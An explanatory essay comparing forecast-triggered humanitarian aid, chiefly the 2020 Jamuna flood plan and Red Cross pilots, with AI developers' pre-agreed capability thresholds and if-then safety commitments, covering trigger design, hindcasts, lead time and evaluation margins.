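# What forecast-triggered humanitarian aid can teach about pre-agreed triggers for AI risk

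## What is a pre-agreed trigger, and why do aid agencies and AI developers use one?

A pre-agreed trigger is a measurable condition, set in advance, that starts a response when it is met. Humanitarian agencies use triggers to send help before the worst effects of a flood, drought or storm. Several AI developers use them to decide when a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Both set triggers in advance so that they can debate when to act before the decision becomes urgent.

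In some years, people living along the Jamuna, as the Brahmaputra is called in Bangladesh, cannot cope with the monsoon flood. In June 2020 UN agencies and the Red Cross and Red Crescent agreed a plan for the coming season, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020). On 4 July a forecast gave a better than even chance of a severe flood in about ten days. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) released its money within four hours, its fastest allocation ever, according to Hassan (2021) in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*. A second forecast on 11 July confirmed the danger, and the agencies began handing out cash and supplies. The river passed the level named in the plan on 14 July. By Hassan's count, more than 220,000 people received help before the water became life-threatening. In the 2017 and 2019 floods, support arrived about 100 days after the peak, according to the Centre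 for Disaster Protection's *The importance of being timely in climate disaster response*.

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, promised to adopt stricter safeguards if a model's biological skills could help someone create dangerous weapons. It first applied these safeguards in May 2025. Programs called classifiers screened users' questions and the model's answers, and tighter security made the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal. Anthropic (2026) says it could not establish whether its models had definitely crossed the biological threshold, but it acted as if they had.

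Aid agencies call what happened in Bangladesh anticipatory action, which is help that comes after a warning but before a hazard or its worst effects arrive, under a plan and funding agreed beforehand. Forecast-based financing is the funding for such action, which donors commit in advance and a fund releases when a forecast passes a set level. Post-shock aid, which agencies organise and deliver after a disaster strikes, is older and still far more common.

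Anthropic's promise was an if-then commitment. Under this kind of commitment, if an AI model has a specified capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place or delay its work (Karnofsky, 2024, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*). The level of ability that meets the "if" part is called a capability threshold. Developers publish their thresholds, tests and safeguards in a document called a frontier safety framework.

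### The five parts of a trigger system

Both systems have the same five parts. The AI column below is based on the weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version).

| Part | Jamuna flood plan, 2020 | AI weapons threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Forecast flow and water level at the Bahadurabad gauging station | Tests of how far a model can help with chemical or biological weapons |
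| Threshold | Readiness: more than a 50% chance, ten days ahead, of flow above 100,000 cubic metres a second. Action: a forecast level, five days ahead, 0.85 metres above the official danger level | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
| Action | About US$53 in cash per household, livestock feed, storage drums, hygiene kits | Classifiers, access controls, monitoring for misuse, security against theft of weights |
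| Resources set aside | US$5.34 million in CERF | No separate fund: the developer's own staff and budget |
| Who or what decides | A Red Crescent-led team confirms the forecast; CERF sends letters approved in advance | The developer judges its own model |

The flood plan had two thresholds because the ten-day forecast gave earlier warning, but the five-day forecast was the one the agencies trusted enough to start the full response. A readiness trigger is the earlier, looser condition. It starts cheap preparation, which in Bangladesh meant choosing which households to pay. An action trigger is the later, stricter condition, and it starts the full response.

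An indicator stands in for the harm. Aid workers care about water in people's houses, but they measure the river's flow at Bahadurabad because it lies near the upstream end of the Jamuna and has a long record. With AI, the indicator is further removed from the harm. The decisive experiment, as Karnofsky describes it, would give a model and basic equipment to determined people without expertise and see whether they managed to produce and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use easier tests, often questions about biology and chemistry. A poor score is fair evidence that the model could not act as an expert adviser, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it could.

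The systems differ most in the last two rows of the table. In Bangladesh, almost nothing was left to decide in July. The monitoring team logged the forecasts twice a day and announced a trigger by email and WhatsApp, after which the agencies could start at once. The UN's senior official in the country could call a meeting, but only to discuss the situation and coordinate with the government. An AI developer, by contrast, runs the tests, interprets them and bears the consequences if they show that the trigger has been met. It also has no money set aside in advance. The nearest equivalent is work done ahead of time. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other safety teams had to hire heavily to have the stricter safeguards ready when models would need them.

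### Hits, misses, false alarms and lead time

A trigger is either met or not, and the event either happens or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes, two right and two wrong. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015), the paper that laid out the method, arranges them in a two-by-two table. Hassan supplies numbers for such a table by comparing the readiness trigger on the Jamuna with river levels since 1987. He counted an event when the water rose above the action level.

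| | River rose above the action level | River stayed below it |
|---|---|---|
| **Readiness trigger met** | Hit: 2 (1988, 2019) | False alarm: 3 (1995, 2003, 2004) |
| **Readiness trigger not met** | Miss: 3 (2013, 2016, 2017) | Correct silence: the remaining years |

So the readiness trigger would have caught two of the five floods, and three of its five alarms would have been false. If it missed a flood, CERF would still pay if the action trigger was met, but the agencies would lose about five days of preparation.

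Which cell a year falls into also depends on how people define the event. On 29 June 2020, days after the UN had approved the plan, a first flood wave rose above the action level and stayed there for 39 hours. The rule required a predicted 72 hours, so the agencies did not act. Under the plan this was a correct silence, though a family with a flooded yard might have called it a miss.

Lead time is the time between the trigger and the harm, and the response has to fit within it. In July 2020, the readiness trigger came ten days before the river crossed the action level. The action trigger should have given five days, but the forecast put the crossing only four days away, and the river crossed a day earlier than forecast, which left three. A short lead time rules out some actions. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues point out that a short-term forecast doesn't leave enough time to build a drainage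 canal, though a seasonal forecast leaves time to clear existing ones.

Unlike aid agencies, which can't postpone a flood, AI developers can postpone a release. But a thief can steal a model's weights before the company has sold access to anyone, so Karnofsky's example commitment covers storing a dangerous model as well as releasing it. He also suggests leaving a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests show that the capability is near.

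The two-by-two table is harder to fill in for AI. If the event is a dangerous capability, a miss is a dangerous model that the tests failed to catch, and a false alarm is a harmless model under heavy safeguards. Someone could in principle find out which had happened, but Anthropic reports that a long laboratory trial it supported left the question open, and that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. If the event is an attack, safeguards that work will prevent it, so a hit looks exactly like a false alarm. Flood aid doesn't have this problem, because giving people 53 dollars doesn't affect whether the Jamuna rises.

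### The problem each field wanted to solve

Aid agencies had many warnings but very little money to act on them. About 88% of humanitarian finance arrived only after a disaster began to do damage, according to figures that Coughlan de Perez and colleagues cite. Their starkest case is Somalia in 2011. Forecasters gave eleven months of early warning, including a specific famine warning three months ahead. Donors funded only 47% of the appeal during several months of urgent warnings. Within two months of the famine declaration, they had given more than the original request, but by then conditions were so much worse that the agencies nearly doubled their appeal.

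The main reasons were that donors disliked paying for something likely but not certain, experts argued over the best way to intervene, and no one in particular had the duty to act on a warning. An official who did act took a personal risk, because the money would look wasted if the drought didn't come. Carrying out a planned action for a forecast event that then doesn't happen is called acting in vain. A trigger agreed in advance removes the personal risk, because the official is following a rule.

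AI developers were in almost the opposite position. They had money but no settled view of what the warning would look like or whether it would come. Anthropic describes its policy as an attempt to address risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy but could emerge quickly. In 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. Putting heavy safeguards on every model would have slowed a lot of harmless work, but waiting for proof of danger might have delayed action too long. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in an international review of AI safety: early action can entrench measures that do not work, while delay can leave society exposed.

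Karnofsky argues that the if-then form lets people who disagree about the risk sign the same commitment. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can sign it, and so can someone who never expects them, because the second person expects to have to do little beyond the testing. This advantage depends on both of them agreeing later that the "if" has come true. A second aim was to put pressure on the companies. Karnofsky, who worked out the idea with the AI evaluation group METR in 2023, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments could do some good without being ironclad, as long as a company would find it embarrassing to fall short.

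### From pilots to present scale

The German government and the Red Cross and Red Crescent began work on forecast-based financing in 2014, according to the German Red Cross's *Together We Stand*, and early pilots followed in Togo and Uganda. The first use outside a trial came in Uganda in November 2015. A flood forecast crossed its threshold on a Thursday, and the next day the Uganda Red Cross gave 370 households jerrycans, soap and a month's supply of water purification tablets, according to the Climate Centre's *‘Humanitarian history’ made as Uganda Red Cross launches forecast-based financing for real* (2015). In February 2020 the UN committed up to US$80 million from CERF to anticipatory action, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN's humanitarian office, and the Jamuna plan was the first to draw on it.

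The yearly counts of the Anticipation Hub, a platform that gathers data from the agencies, show growth since then. The figures below come from PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action in 2024* and, for 2025, from Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026).

| Year | Times agencies activated a plan | Money released (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 47 | 53.8 |
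| 2023 | 98 | 198 |
| 2024 | 121 | 110.7 |
| 2025 | 146 | almost 120 |

The sums depend on the weather as well as on donors, because a plan pays out only when its trigger is met. The number of plans in force is a better measure of commitment, and it rose from 154 in 2024 to 262 in 2025. In 2025, plans were activated in 54 countries and reached 9.6 million people. That last figure needs some care because, according to Anticipation Hub's *Notes for Tables A1 A2 and A3*, the detailed data for 2025 also count people reached through early warnings, whom some agencies do not regard as direct recipients.

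Even so, forecast-triggered aid remains a small share of humanitarian aid. Development Initiatives' *Pre-arranged finance for anticipatory action* calculates that the plans in force in 2023 had budgets equal to 0.7% of international humanitarian assistance, while earlier research had judged about a fifth of humanitarian needs to be highly predictable.

AI developers have a shorter history with pre-agreed triggers. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, and the other three therefore lack the condition that a pre-agreed trigger depends on. Eight of the twelve state conditions under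 which the company would halt development.

Lawmakers have made part of the practice mandatory. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and describe the thresholds they use. The European Union's code of practice calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its commitments in one important respect. It separated the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* prefers this candour to promises the company would not keep, but warns that other developers might use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The thresholds still had some effect in late 2026. In November Anthropic determined that it had met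 its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On 30 November its chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

The two practices developed separately and from different sources. Forecast-based financing drew on index insurance, which pays out based on a measurement rather than an assessment of damage. One policy in northern Peru paid for the floods of February to April based on sea temperatures in the previous November and December. Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Insurers first ask how often the index will be wrong and what that will cost, whereas a biosafety level is based on the containment a given hazard requires.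 A comparison of the two fields has to begin from this difference, because aid agencies have spent a decade on the insurer's question, while AI developers inherited the question of containment.

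## How is a humanitarian trigger set?

To set a trigger, an aid agency has to decide how bad a flood must be before it counts, how likely it must look before anyone spends money, and how many days the response needs. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues turned these decisions into a procedure in 2015, for Red Cross pilots in Uganda and Togo. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2016), in *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*, then worked through it with data from north-eastern Uganda. The UN's 2020 plan for the Jamuna took roughly the same steps:

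1. Use records of past damage to find the level at which the hazard starts to hurt people.
2. List the possible actions and the days each one needs.
3. Find a forecast that is reliable enough that many days ahead.
4. Run the forecast over past years and count the hits, misses and false alarms.
5. Choose the level that starts the response, given how often the fund can afford to pay.
6. Write down who acts, and with what money.

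### Finding the danger level

The danger level is the point at which a hazard begins to cause losses that early action could prevent. In Uganda, the researchers had eight records of flooding around Magoro between 2009 and mid-2014, and 13 newspaper reports from the wider district. The river that floods there, the Apapi, had no gauge, so they used simulated flows from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a worldwide model that turns rainfall forecasts into river forecasts. They plotted these flows against the dates of the reported floods and looked for a flow level that separated flood years from the rest.

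The researchers chose the 95th percentile as the threshold, a level that the modelled flow exceeds on about one day in twenty. With a threshold below the 93rd percentile, some years without a disaster counted as flood years, and above the 99th, hardly any year did. They call the choice subjective, which was hard to avoid with only three flood years on record.

On the Jamuna, planners could base the trigger on the height of people's houses. The government's official danger level is roughly the height of the fields. In 2015 surveyors measured houses in Bogra district, and villagers explained that a flood is worst when water comes over the floor, because then they have to leave. That happens about a metre above the danger level, a height the river reaches about once in ten years. The five-day forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the planners subtracted 15 centimetres. According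 to Hassan, this is why the action trigger uses 0.85 metres above the danger level.

Any single trigger level is a compromise, because people build at different heights. In one ward of 450 houses, yards ranged from 15 to 18 metres above the survey's zero point. After the 2020 flood, interviews with 9,100 people suggested that water had come over the floor in about 60% of houses. Hassan suspects that the planners' assumption about floor heights needs to be rechecked.

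### Matching actions to the days available

The Uganda Red Cross drew up its list of actions in workshops and in talks with people in the flood-prone villages. It kept three.

| Action | Days to complete | Days of benefit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hand out jerrycans, soap and chlorine tablets | 4 | 30 |
| Dig trenches around homes to divert water | 4 | 90 |
| Bag food and move it to stores on high ground | 7 | 30 |

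These times assume that staff buy supplies and train volunteers at the start of the flood season. Without that preparation, a forecast four days ahead would be too late for any of the three.

How long an action's benefit lasts affects what counts as a hit. A family with a month's supply of chlorine tablets is still prepared if the flood comes five days later than forecast, so a lasting benefit makes an imprecise forecast much more useful. The researchers therefore counted a hit whenever a flood came while the action's benefit lasted, and they did not let a new forecast start the same action again until that period was over.

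The managers also said how many times in ten they would accept acting in vain. For the three actions in the table, they agreed on about five. Evacuation was removed from the list because about a quarter of them would not accept doing it in vain even once. The whole system depended on this 50% figure, although the researchers warn that people asked for a probability often say 50% when they mean they don't know.

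### Testing the forecast on past years

A hindcast tests a forecasting method on past years. Analysts compare the dates when the forecast would have triggered the response with the dates of actual floods. They repeat the comparison at several probability thresholds, because a lower threshold catches more floods but produces more false alarms.

A low trigger level can produce many false alarms. A rainfall alert in England and Wales had three grades, for a 10%, 20% and 40% chance of extreme rain. Of 36 alerts at the lowest grade, nine (25%) preceded flooding in the areas studied. Emergency responders said they could do little more than raise awareness if fewer than 70% of alerts were right. The Uganda Red Cross accepted a lower share of correct alerts because handing out soap unnecessarily does little harm.

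GloFAS runs its forecast 51 times with slightly different weather, and the probability of a flood is the share of runs in which the river passes the danger level. For the Uganda hindcast, the researchers had 2,014 days of old GloFAS forecasts to compare with readings from the area's only river gauge. That was too few to measure the error rate for rare floods precisely. To estimate the uncertainty, they cut the record into 60-day blocks, drew blocks at random to build 10,000 alternative records, and calculated the share of false alarms in each.

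More than half the alarms were false in 24% of the alternative records with a trigger at a 30% chance of flooding, 19% with a trigger at 50%, and 18% with a trigger at 70%. On this evidence, a stricter trigger gave very little extra protection against false alarms, and the system had roughly a one in five chance of breaking the limit the managers had set. The Uganda Red Cross went ahead with the system anyway. The first forecast to meet its trigger, in November 2015, proved correct, according to *Ugandan early flood warning system triggers pre-disaster humanitarian action* (2015).

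After comparing several forecasts, the Jamuna planners chose GloFAS for the readiness trigger and a single predicted water level from Bangladesh's Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre for the action trigger. In an earlier test, the centre's forecast had predicted 67% of floods, and 29% of its alarms were false. But that test used the ordinary danger level at a station further downstream, so it is only a rough guide to how well the forecast predicts the rarer floods the plan was meant for.

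The hindcast of the Jamuna readiness trigger showed two hits, three false alarms and three misses since 1987, but these results also depend on how the analysts set it up. They counted a flood only if the river stayed above the action level for three days in a row. The river's yearly peak passed that level eight times after 1988, compared with four floods in the hindcast. The analysts also appear to have used the flow that GloFAS simulated for each past year, not the forecasts it would have issued ten days earlier. Real forecasts would probably have done worse. There were only five alarms, so one more false alarm would have cut the success rate from 40% to 33%. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* gives both 40% and 30% for this rate.

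Analysts at the Centre for Humanitarian Data tested the two forecasts separately and then together, because they wanted both triggers to activate for the same floods. The agencies revised the thresholds after seeing the results.

A forecast also has to show where to act. Before the July 2020 flood, the monitoring team's map marked 133 unions, the smallest units of local government, as likely to suffer serious damage. A later map, based on the flood centre's data for 15 July, marked 129. The totals were close, but the counts for individual districts differed. In Kurigram, the team's map marked 24 unions and the later map marked 41.

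### Return periods and what a fund can afford

A return period is the average time between events of a given size. A one-in-five-year flood has a 20% chance of happening in any year, and a one-in-ten-year flood has a 10% chance. These are averages, so two such floods can come in consecutive years.

Funds ask for a return period because it keeps early money for shocks that people cannot handle by themselves and gives the yearly probability of an extreme event, as PreventionWeb's *Well-designed triggers support decision-making for anticipatory action* explains. A fund can use that probability to work out how much money to hold.

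The 2015 paper gives a formula for expected spending. If acting once costs *C*, and the trigger would have produced *a* hits and *b* false alarms over *n* past periods, the expected spending per period is *C* × (*a* + *b*) / *n*, plus any extra cost of undoing preparations after a false alarm. The fund pays for false alarms as well as hits, so a trigger that fires too easily is expensive even if it catches every flood. The German Red Cross had provided fixed amounts of €100,000 for Uganda and €50,000 for Togo, so the planners started with the budget and worked out which actions they could afford. Deciding whether acting is worth its cost at a given probability requires a separate calculation, which also includes the loss that acting could prevent.

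According to the hindcast, at least one of the Jamuna triggers would have released CERF's money in eight of the 33 years from 1987 to 2019, or about one year in four. CERF limited its exposure by guaranteeing only one payout during the two-year pilot. A fund that supports many plans also risks several triggers being met in the same year. *Financing the Forecast-based Early Action Protocols* models the risk that the Red Cross fund runs out of money, and tests how much the estimate depends on how often triggers are met and how strongly they are correlated.

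Estimates of return periods depend on which years of records analysts use, and they can become outdated. The one-in-ten-year level on the Jamuna is 20.5 metres based on records from 1964 to 2020, but 20.7 metres if the records start in 1991. The river passed the action level in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. Hassan suggests that climate change, silt in the channel or both may be responsible. Planners had chosen that level because floods rarely reached it, so a fund that relied on the old estimate of flood frequency would have underestimated its costs.

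A return period also depends on the data used to calculate it. In GloFAS, a flow of 100,000 cubic metres a second on the Jamuna occurs about once in five years, but in the gauge records a slightly smaller flow occurs only about once in 50 years. The readiness trigger still works because the planners compare a GloFAS forecast with a GloFAS threshold, but comparing that number with the river's actual flow would be misleading.

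Two agencies can also choose different return periods for the same place. In 2020 the Bangladesh Red Crescent's own plan for the same gauge used a one-in-ten-year flow as its readiness threshold. A forecast met that threshold on 24 June, according to the Red Crescent's *Forecast based early action triggered in Bangladesh for Floods EAP2019BD02*. The flood wave that followed peaked on 30 June, below the one-in-ten-year level.

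### Two stages, and a way to stop

The Jamuna plan set aside the days between its two triggers for cheap preparation. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) would check that families' mobile payment accounts worked, and the UN Population Fund (UNFPA) would move hygiene kits from its warehouse to the districts. After the action trigger, WFP would send the cash and UNFPA would hand out the kits.

The Red Crescent planned to pay 6,000 families, including people who were not on any existing list and had no mobile account. Its volunteers needed the extra days provided by the readiness trigger to find them, so this part of the plan could not go ahead without that trigger.

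The plan also fixed each agency's funding. WFP had US$4.25 million, including the Red Crescent's share. UNFPA had about US$589,000, and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had US$500,000 to protect livestock, seeds and tools. Nobody could change the agencies' projects once a trigger had been met. Bank transfers would have taken too long, so the agencies arranged to spend their own money first.

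Such detail matters because people who receive a warning may not act on it. In England and Wales, 86% of emergency responders who received the rainfall alerts found them useful, but only 59% took any action after the lowest-grade alerts. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues therefore wanted written procedures that specify the forecast, the action, the cost and the person responsible.

A stop mechanism is a rule for halting the response if a later forecast no longer supports it. It must specify when to check the forecast again, what result would halt the work, and which steps staff can still reverse. The two-stage design used on the Jamuna covered much of this by stopping the response unless a second forecast confirmed the danger. Between the two triggers, agencies could spend CERF's money only on agreed preparations. If no action trigger came by 31 October, the end of the season, they had to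 return what they had not spent.

Stopping is harder after the action trigger. Staff can return undelivered storage drums to a warehouse, but they can't easily recover cash already sent to a family's phone. A farmer can't undo an early harvest, one of the steps FAO planned to recommend. A stop rule is most useful when the forecast can change quickly and the costliest steps come last. A cyclone is the obvious example, because its predicted path can shift away from a coast within a day.

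Even with a detailed plan, the monitoring team had to use some judgment in July 2020. According to WFP, the GloFAS forecast of 4 July put the severe flood between 14 and 16 July, while an experimental forecast pointed to 18 July. On 11 July the team found a gap in the rule. The water had to stay above the action level for three days, but the national forecast covered only five days and predicted the water would cross that level on the fourth. The team consulted longer-range forecasts to judge whether the flood would last.

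Afterwards, both WFP and the Red Crescent wanted a readiness trigger 15 days ahead, since the ten-day forecast had in practice given them eight or nine days. But GloFAS was less accurate at that range. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 at ten days and 0.61 at fifteen, though from only one year of data. In January 2023 the UN agreed to extend the approach to more flood-prone areas and add a plan for cyclones, according to OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025).

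### Slow hazards such as drought

The method suits a large river with a long gauge record. Setting a trigger for drought is harder, because drought develops over months and forecasts that far ahead are weak. Seasonal forecasts give the chance that a season will be wetter or drier than normal, and the standard ones contain little information about extremes.

Forecasters warned of drought in southern Africa because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world. Farmers planted less, and the drought did not come. The public backlash in 1998 showed that many people had mistaken a raised chance of drought for a firm prediction.

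A weak forecast can still justify cheap steps. In 2008 the Red Cross office in West Africa bought relief supplies early because a seasonal forecast pointed to heavy rain. When floods came, supplies were available in about two days, compared with about 40 before.

For larger sums, drought planners usually add signs they can already observe, such as rainfall so far, the state of pasture in satellite images, food prices and the number of people short of food. An observation can serve as a forecast when the harm comes later. In Togo, Red Cross volunteers watch coloured river gauges and warn villages downstream when the water reaches red. Failed rains are a similar warning of hunger after the harvest, but months ahead instead of hours.

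Observed signs are more certain than a seasonal forecast, but they come later. By the time food prices have risen, some families are already eating less, so it is hard to say whether aid is anticipatory action or an early response. The *Pilot phase Review* (2025) from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) suggests counting aid as anticipatory if the information that triggers it points to a future peak in need. IFRC's emergency fund already has separate drought guidance, with different time limits for the work.

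### The Red Cross fund's rules

That fund, the Disaster Response Emergency Fund (DREF), has paid for forecast-triggered action since May 2018. A national society submits a plan, called an early action protocol. IFRC's specialists review it, and a committee of national societies and the Climate Centre approves it against published criteria. The fund releases the money when the trigger is met, according to Anticipation Hub's *Forecast-based Action by the DREF*. IFRC reports that anticipatory action received 12.7 million Swiss francs in 2025, 16% of the fund's total.

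Societies can apply for a full protocol or, since 2022, a simplified one. A full protocol lasts five years and has been meant for events that happen about once every five years, though that frequency predates the procedures the fund adopted in June 2025. As of November 2025, a simplified protocol lasted two years and was limited to 220,000 francs. Simplified protocols usually take six to twelve months to develop, about half as long as full ones, but approval is no faster, averaging 205 days compared with 191 for a full protocol.

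IFRC's *DREF Simplified Early Action Protocol Review Checklist* sets looser rules for simplified protocols. The society must give evidence of past damage, state its trigger clearly, name who will monitor it, and aim to finish the work within the lead time. It should reach at least 2,000 people. Reviewers also check whether the money can arrive in time and whether stored goods will last the full two years. The checklist does not require a return period or a minimum success rate in a hindcast.

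This openness has let in societies that had never applied for such funding, but it has left them unsure what the fund expects. IFRC's reviewers found no shared minimum standard for a simplified trigger, and societies struggled most with analysing past damage and choosing a threshold. By June 2025 societies had activated five simplified protocols. The hazard arrived in Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Greece, but not in Nepal or Djibouti. In two of the three countries where it arrived, the societies activated their protocols much closer to the event than planned and so missed chances to protect people.

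The reviewers want the fund to specify what kind of trigger is good enough for each hazard, whether a society may act when its formal trigger has not been met, and who could authorise that. Letting societies do so would help one that can see a flood coming even though its chosen indicator has not moved, but it would also bring back some of the last-minute argument that pre-agreed triggers are meant to avoid.

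## How are AI capability triggers set?

The Jamuna planners could start from records of past floods, but a developer that wants to prevent an AI-assisted biological attack has no such records. It has to imagine the attack and work back to something it can measure. In his 2024 paper on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Karnofsky starts with a threat, identifies the capability that would make it real, looks for a test that would give warning, and states which safeguards would be required if the test gives that warning.

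### From a threat to a safeguard

Karnofsky's worked example is a chemical or biological weapon. Some of these weapons can be made without a large budget or materials that are very hard to obtain. The public is protected because few people know how to make them, and very few of those people want to. An AI model that could replace an expert adviser would weaken that protection, because anyone with access to the model would have the expertise. Karnofsky treats this as a hypothesis. Nobody had shown publicly that remote advice, even from a human expert, could get a beginner through the work.

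Karnofsky then describes the capability precisely enough for people to debate it. A model has the capability if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The definition has the same purpose as the floor heights in Bogra, which planners used to decide how much water counted as a disaster. But he doesn't specify how much damage is catastrophic, and offers the Covid-19 pandemic only as a point of reference.

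Researchers can't run the ideal test, which would be to give the model to such people and see whether they succeed. The closest alternative is a laboratory trial in which volunteers attempt the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that doesn't spread between people. These trials are slow and expensive. Researchers can also ask a human expert to play the part of a future AI model. They let one group of volunteers message the expert and compare it with a control group that can't, which shows where advice helps most. If the expert's help made no difference, the threat would look doubtful. Researchers can then turn the expert's answers into quick automated tests. The simplest tests are questions about biology and chemistry, which made up most of the testing in 2024.

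If the model has the capability, the developer must meet two conditions. It may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and it may store the model only where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can check the first condition by trying to extract the advice. Security against theft is harder to check because one weakness can undo many good precautions. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not even keep the model, so it would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appeared.

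### Which capabilities get a trigger

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes criteria for choosing which capabilities to use as triggers. The threat must be plausible, possible soon, and require safeguards that are hard to build, because if an easy fix exists, the developer should simply adopt it. There must also be a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. He leaves out fraud, for example, because banks would probably respond to the first incidents before losses grew that large.

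OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a similar filter. To be tracked, a capability must be measurable and able to cause severe harm that is sudden or impossible to repair. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The tracked areas are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

The two lists differ on persuasion. Karnofsky includes a model that makes professional persuasion far cheaper per vote changed. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now handles it through other rules. Harm that builds up through many small incidents may be serious, but there is no obvious moment to act on it. Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments are poorly suited to such risks. Aid agencies have a similar difficulty with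 drought, though they can at least monitor rainfall and food prices.

A threshold also needs a baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help to beginners against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares help with new weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a developer could compare each model with the previous one and find only small increases, even if the total increase was large.

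### Why developers test for something easier

Most AI tests are proxies for the dangerous capability. They work best when the dangerous task requires the tested skill. If a model can't explain why a routine laboratory procedure failed, it can't guide a beginner through a harder one. A good score proves much less than a poor one, so easy tests become less useful as models improve. Once every new model passes them, they no longer provide reassurance.

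Karnofsky proposes the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test a developer could run within about a year. For weapons, the developer might test whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a catastrophe, but the developer would have no practical way left to test this. He thinks the developer should then act as though the capability may well be present.

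A test can also understate what a model can do if the testers don't draw out its full abilities. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous questions, gives it the best tools available, and still treats the score as a minimum. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, but it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

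The opposite error happens when a model has seen the answers during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. A river gauge doesn't need replacing for this reason, because earlier measurements don't affect the river's level.

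OpenAI first runs cheap automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have reached the dangerous level. If the result needs checking, the company can order a more expensive "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. The indicative threshold is the closest AI equivalent to the forecast level on the Jamuna, but outsiders can't tell from the framework how strict it is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't describe the tests in detail.

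### Safety margins and the time between tests

An early-warning test is one that a model should pass before it has the dangerous capability. The safety margin is the gap between the level of capability needed to pass the test and the level that is dangerous. This margin gives the developer time to prepare safeguards and allows for errors in the test.

Anthropic's 2023 policy measured the margin in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. A model that had just reached the warning level was supposed to need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase, so it would test a model that fell just short of the warning level again before the model had used up the margin.

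This works only if someone can predict what six times more compute will do. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It relied instead on past observations and rough estimates. The Jamuna planners, by contrast, knew their forecast's typical error and could lower the trigger to allow for it.

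The time between tests also uses up lead time. On the Jamuna, the equivalent delay was a matter of hours, but for an AI model it could be months. Suppose a model takes nine months to go from the warning level to the dangerous one, and its developer tests every six months. If the model reaches the warning level the day after a test, six months pass before the next one. If that test takes a month, only two months remain to build the safeguards. Testing every three months would leave five months.

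More frequent testing can also lead to rushed work. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval between tests. The company finished one round three days late, decided that the extra time had improved the tests, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. Rushed testers may miss a capability, but more careful testing may delay its discovery. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks, but did not announce until 1 September that the model had reached it, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra*.

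Developers now link much of their testing to releases. OpenAI tests every major model before release, and can test earlier if it expects severe risks during development. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it determines that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis.

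OpenAI also has something close to a readiness trigger. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, the company starts work on the safeguards before it makes a formal decision. Its lower threshold for AI that improves AI is similarly meant to ensure that security and safety research is well advanced before a model reaches the higher one. Either of two conditions is enough to meet the higher threshold. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The second, a lagging indicator, is AI progress at five times its 2024 speed for several months. Like food prices in a drought, the lagging indicator is more certain but appears after the change has begun.

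### The thresholds at three developers

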